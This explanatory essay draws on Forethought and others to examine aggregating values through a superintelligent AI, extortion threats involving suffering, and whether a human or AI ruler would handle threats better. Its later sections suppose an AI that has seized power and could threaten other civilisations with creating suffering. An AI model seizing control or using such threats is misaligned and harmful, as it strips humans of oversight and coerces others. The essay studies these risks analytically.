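Removing the lottery would take away Bill's advantage, but also the protection for minorities. Cederborg describes a 51% majority who agree about everything and think it would be quite nice to see the other 49% suffer. In ordinary politics, they wouldn't risk a civil war over such a mild wish, but a superintelligent AI that did as they wished would remove that risk.

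Another proposal would let delegates vote only for outcomes that make nobody worse off. That rules out Bill's punishments, but it also rules out every other option, because among billions of people somebody will object to anything the AI does, including doing nothing.

The AI could instead rescale each person's preferences to have the same variance, then add them up. This gives enormous power to people with very narrow tastes. Suppose the AI has 10²² options. An ordinary person likes half of them and dislikes the other half, while one obsessive man likes a single option and hates all the rest equally. After rescaling, the gap between a liked and a disliked option is 2 points for the ordinary person and about √(10²²), or 100 billion points, for the obsessive man. If eight billion ordinary people all disliked his favourite, their preferences against it would add up to only 16 billion points,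 so he would win even if it were the worst outcome they could imagine.

Cederborg suggests that the AI should ignore any wish about a person unless the wish expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or the person approves of the AI considering it. The AI would then ignore Bill's wish to punish Ann and Carol, so he would have nothing to bargain with. The persecutors Popper described, who burned people to save the victims' souls, would have claimed to be acting out of concern. But Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the rule would exclude such punishments. A bigger gap is that the rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults. Chickens, or digital minds that somebody creates later, would have to rely on others to represent their interests.

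These problems weaken the case for combining many people's values, which one of Habryka's critics preferred to trusting a single ruler. But they don't make autocracy better. If a real lottery chose one of the three delegates as dictator, Ann's prospects would be worth −32.7, worse than the −20 she gets from the deal. The lottery would probably lead to a good future, but it would also risk a much greater disaster than the moderate one that the parliament makes certain.

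### Threats by people who don't want the suffering

Bill votes for the punishment he wants, so he isn't making a threat. Someone who makes a threat may have no wish to carry it out. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. If they had traded instead, both could have been glad they did.

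The more Bob cares about the mistreatment, the more he will give up to prevent it. Suppose he values it at −50 and thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice would go through with it. He would be better off giving up anything worth up to 10 units than taking that risk. If he cared half as much, his limit would be 5, and if he didn't care at all, Alice would have no reason to threaten him.

Even a threat that usually fails can be worth making. Suppose Alice gains 10 units when a target gives in and loses 1 when she has to carry out the threat. She comes out ahead if more than one target in eleven gives in. If one in five does, she gains overall, even though four out of five of her threats end in suffering that neither side wanted. She would stop if she knew everybody would refuse, but if she underestimates a target's determination, the target may refuse and the animals will suffer anyway.

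More agreement about suffering could therefore make things better or worse, depending on whether Alice shares it. If she came to hate carrying out the threat, so that she lost 100 units by doing it instead of 1, the threat would be worth making only if more than 91% of targets gave in. If everyone except Alice came to care more, she could demand more. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help people trade. Alice could presumably use the same technology to commit to a threat she would otherwise be too squeamish to carry out.

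Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold something good. Forethought worries less about these threats because, for the same sacrifice, Alice can usually put more pressure on Bob by threatening to cause harm. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people like Alice even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

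Laws against blackmail and extortion mostly concern harm to the person being threatened, so they may not cover Alice's threat to Bob, which is to harm animals. Forethought takes such gaps in existing law as a sign that it may be very hard to define these threats objectively, and isn't sure that different groups would accept a system that reliably prevented them.

Researchers have published very little about any of this. Forethought says that learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely, which makes people reluctant to share their work. The lack of publications is therefore weak evidence about how serious the problem is. Forethought also says it hasn't studied the subject in depth, and it cites only Jesse Clifton's 2019 introduction to a research agenda on conflict and AI and Tobias Baumann's 2018 article on *surrogate goals*. Baumann's idea is that an agent could give itself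 something harmless to care about, so that people would threaten that instead.

### What a few carried-out threats would cost

Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats in the worst way possible, and the other 99% to create the best things possible. If value grows in proportion to resources and bads count as much as goods, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, on Forethought's scale. With MacAskill's weights of 4 to 10 for bads, it is worth between 0.95 and 0.89. If bads count 100 times as much as goods, it is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. Yudkowsky's example has the same figures, but the 1% there is a share of voters instead of resources.

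The loss can be much larger if there is a limit to how good a future can be, provided the limit applies to the difference humanity makes. A limit on the value of the whole universe would matter little. Forethought explains that the universe is so large that humanity could change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range value would still grow almost in proportion to resources.

The earlier example of a civilisation spread over 10²² stars shows the effect. Suppose that x star systems full of good things are worth x/(1 + x), so that one system is worth half the maximum. If value also has a floor, x systems full of bad things are worth −x/(1 + x). If it has no floor, they are worth −x. Suppose also that carrying out threats takes up 1% of the stars, or 10²⁰ of them.

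| How value adds up | Bads count the same as goods | Each bad counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Upper limit and floor, bads subtracted from goods first | about 1 | about −1 |
| Upper limit and floor, goods and bads valued separately | about 0 | about 0 |
| Upper limit but no floor, goods and bads valued separately | about −10²⁰ | about −10²² |

Only two of these eight futures, those with values near 1, are mostly great, and both depend on bads not counting for much more than goods. The one on the second row also depends on a questionable way of adding up value. If each bad counts as much as 100 goods, reducing the threats from 1% of resources to 0.98% would raise the future's value from about −1 to about 1. Forethought finds it strange that such a small change could matter so much, and considers it more natural to value goods and bads separately. It thinks the view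 on the last row, which has no lower limit, is perhaps the least implausible of those with an upper limit. On that view, threats carried out in even one star system would cancel all the good in the other 10²².

The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has estimated how common such threats would be. If people could prevent them, Forethought expects bargaining to produce a mostly great future by the standards of every view that puts a low enough upper limit on value. People whose views set no limit would still want to use the same resources in incompatible ways, as the two hedonists did. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* concludes that preventing threats would be worth a lot of effort, but that it might be quite hard and failure could leave the future worse than nothing.

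### Which ruler would handle threats better?

Concentrated power makes moral bargains less likely to succeed, because a small group of rulers may include nobody with the right values. But it also leaves far fewer people able to threaten one another. A ruler with lasting control has little to fear at home from anyone like Alice. He might still face threats from a rival state during his takeover, and later from aliens or from a distant colony that had become independent. He could also make threats himself.

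The indifferent AI from the factory-farming example would give up nothing to spare anyone pain, so nobody could extort anything from it by threatening to hurt others. But if it met a civilisation that did care, it could threaten to create suffering and would have no qualms about doing so. The mildly caring AI would give up a millionth of its resources to prevent suffering, which could amount to 20,000 galaxies, so it might still attract a threat. A human ruler who had come to see all suffering as terrible would be the most tempting target of the three.

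Davidson expects an AI to handle threats better than a human because any AI that seized power would have to be extremely smart. In his Forethought essay, he calls this "a very big deal", and he also expects an AI to do better at *commitment games*, where each side tries to gain an advantage by binding itself to a course of action. But a human ruler could rely on an AI's advice, and a commenter discussing the essay on LessWrong pointed out that any human who took over the world would do most of his observing and deciding through AI.

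A human ruler would still have to accept the advice. The safest response to a threat might be to give in quietly or ignore an insult, but a belligerent man who had won the world by never backing down might refuse. His stubbornness could protect him if others knew about it, since nobody gains by threatening someone who always refuses. But if the other side had already committed to its threat, or was just as stubborn, his refusal would bring about the threatened suffering.

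A more skilled AI would probably misjudge its targets less often, so it would have to carry out fewer of its threats, but it might also find more threats worth making. Experiments with simple games offer a little evidence about how AIs handle conflict. In one that a LessWrong commenter quoted, GPT-4 played a repeated game where each player could cooperate or cheat, and it never cooperated again with a partner who had cheated once. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents all ended up refusing to. These models were much weaker than today's and had nothing to lose, so the results are weak evidence of how an AI ruler would respond to a real ultimatum.

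Threats could change the result of the earlier comparison between human and AI rule. In one case, human rule was always better because reflection had cut the human ruler's risk of causing vast suffering to 0.2%, against 0.5% for the AI. If the same reflection also made him a more tempting target, and the suffering from threats he refused added 0.4 percentage points, his total risk would be 0.6%. AI rule would then be less bad if a catastrophe were bad enough to cancel more than 250 best feasible futures. If he took good advice and halved the added risk, his total would be 0.4%, and human rule would be better again.
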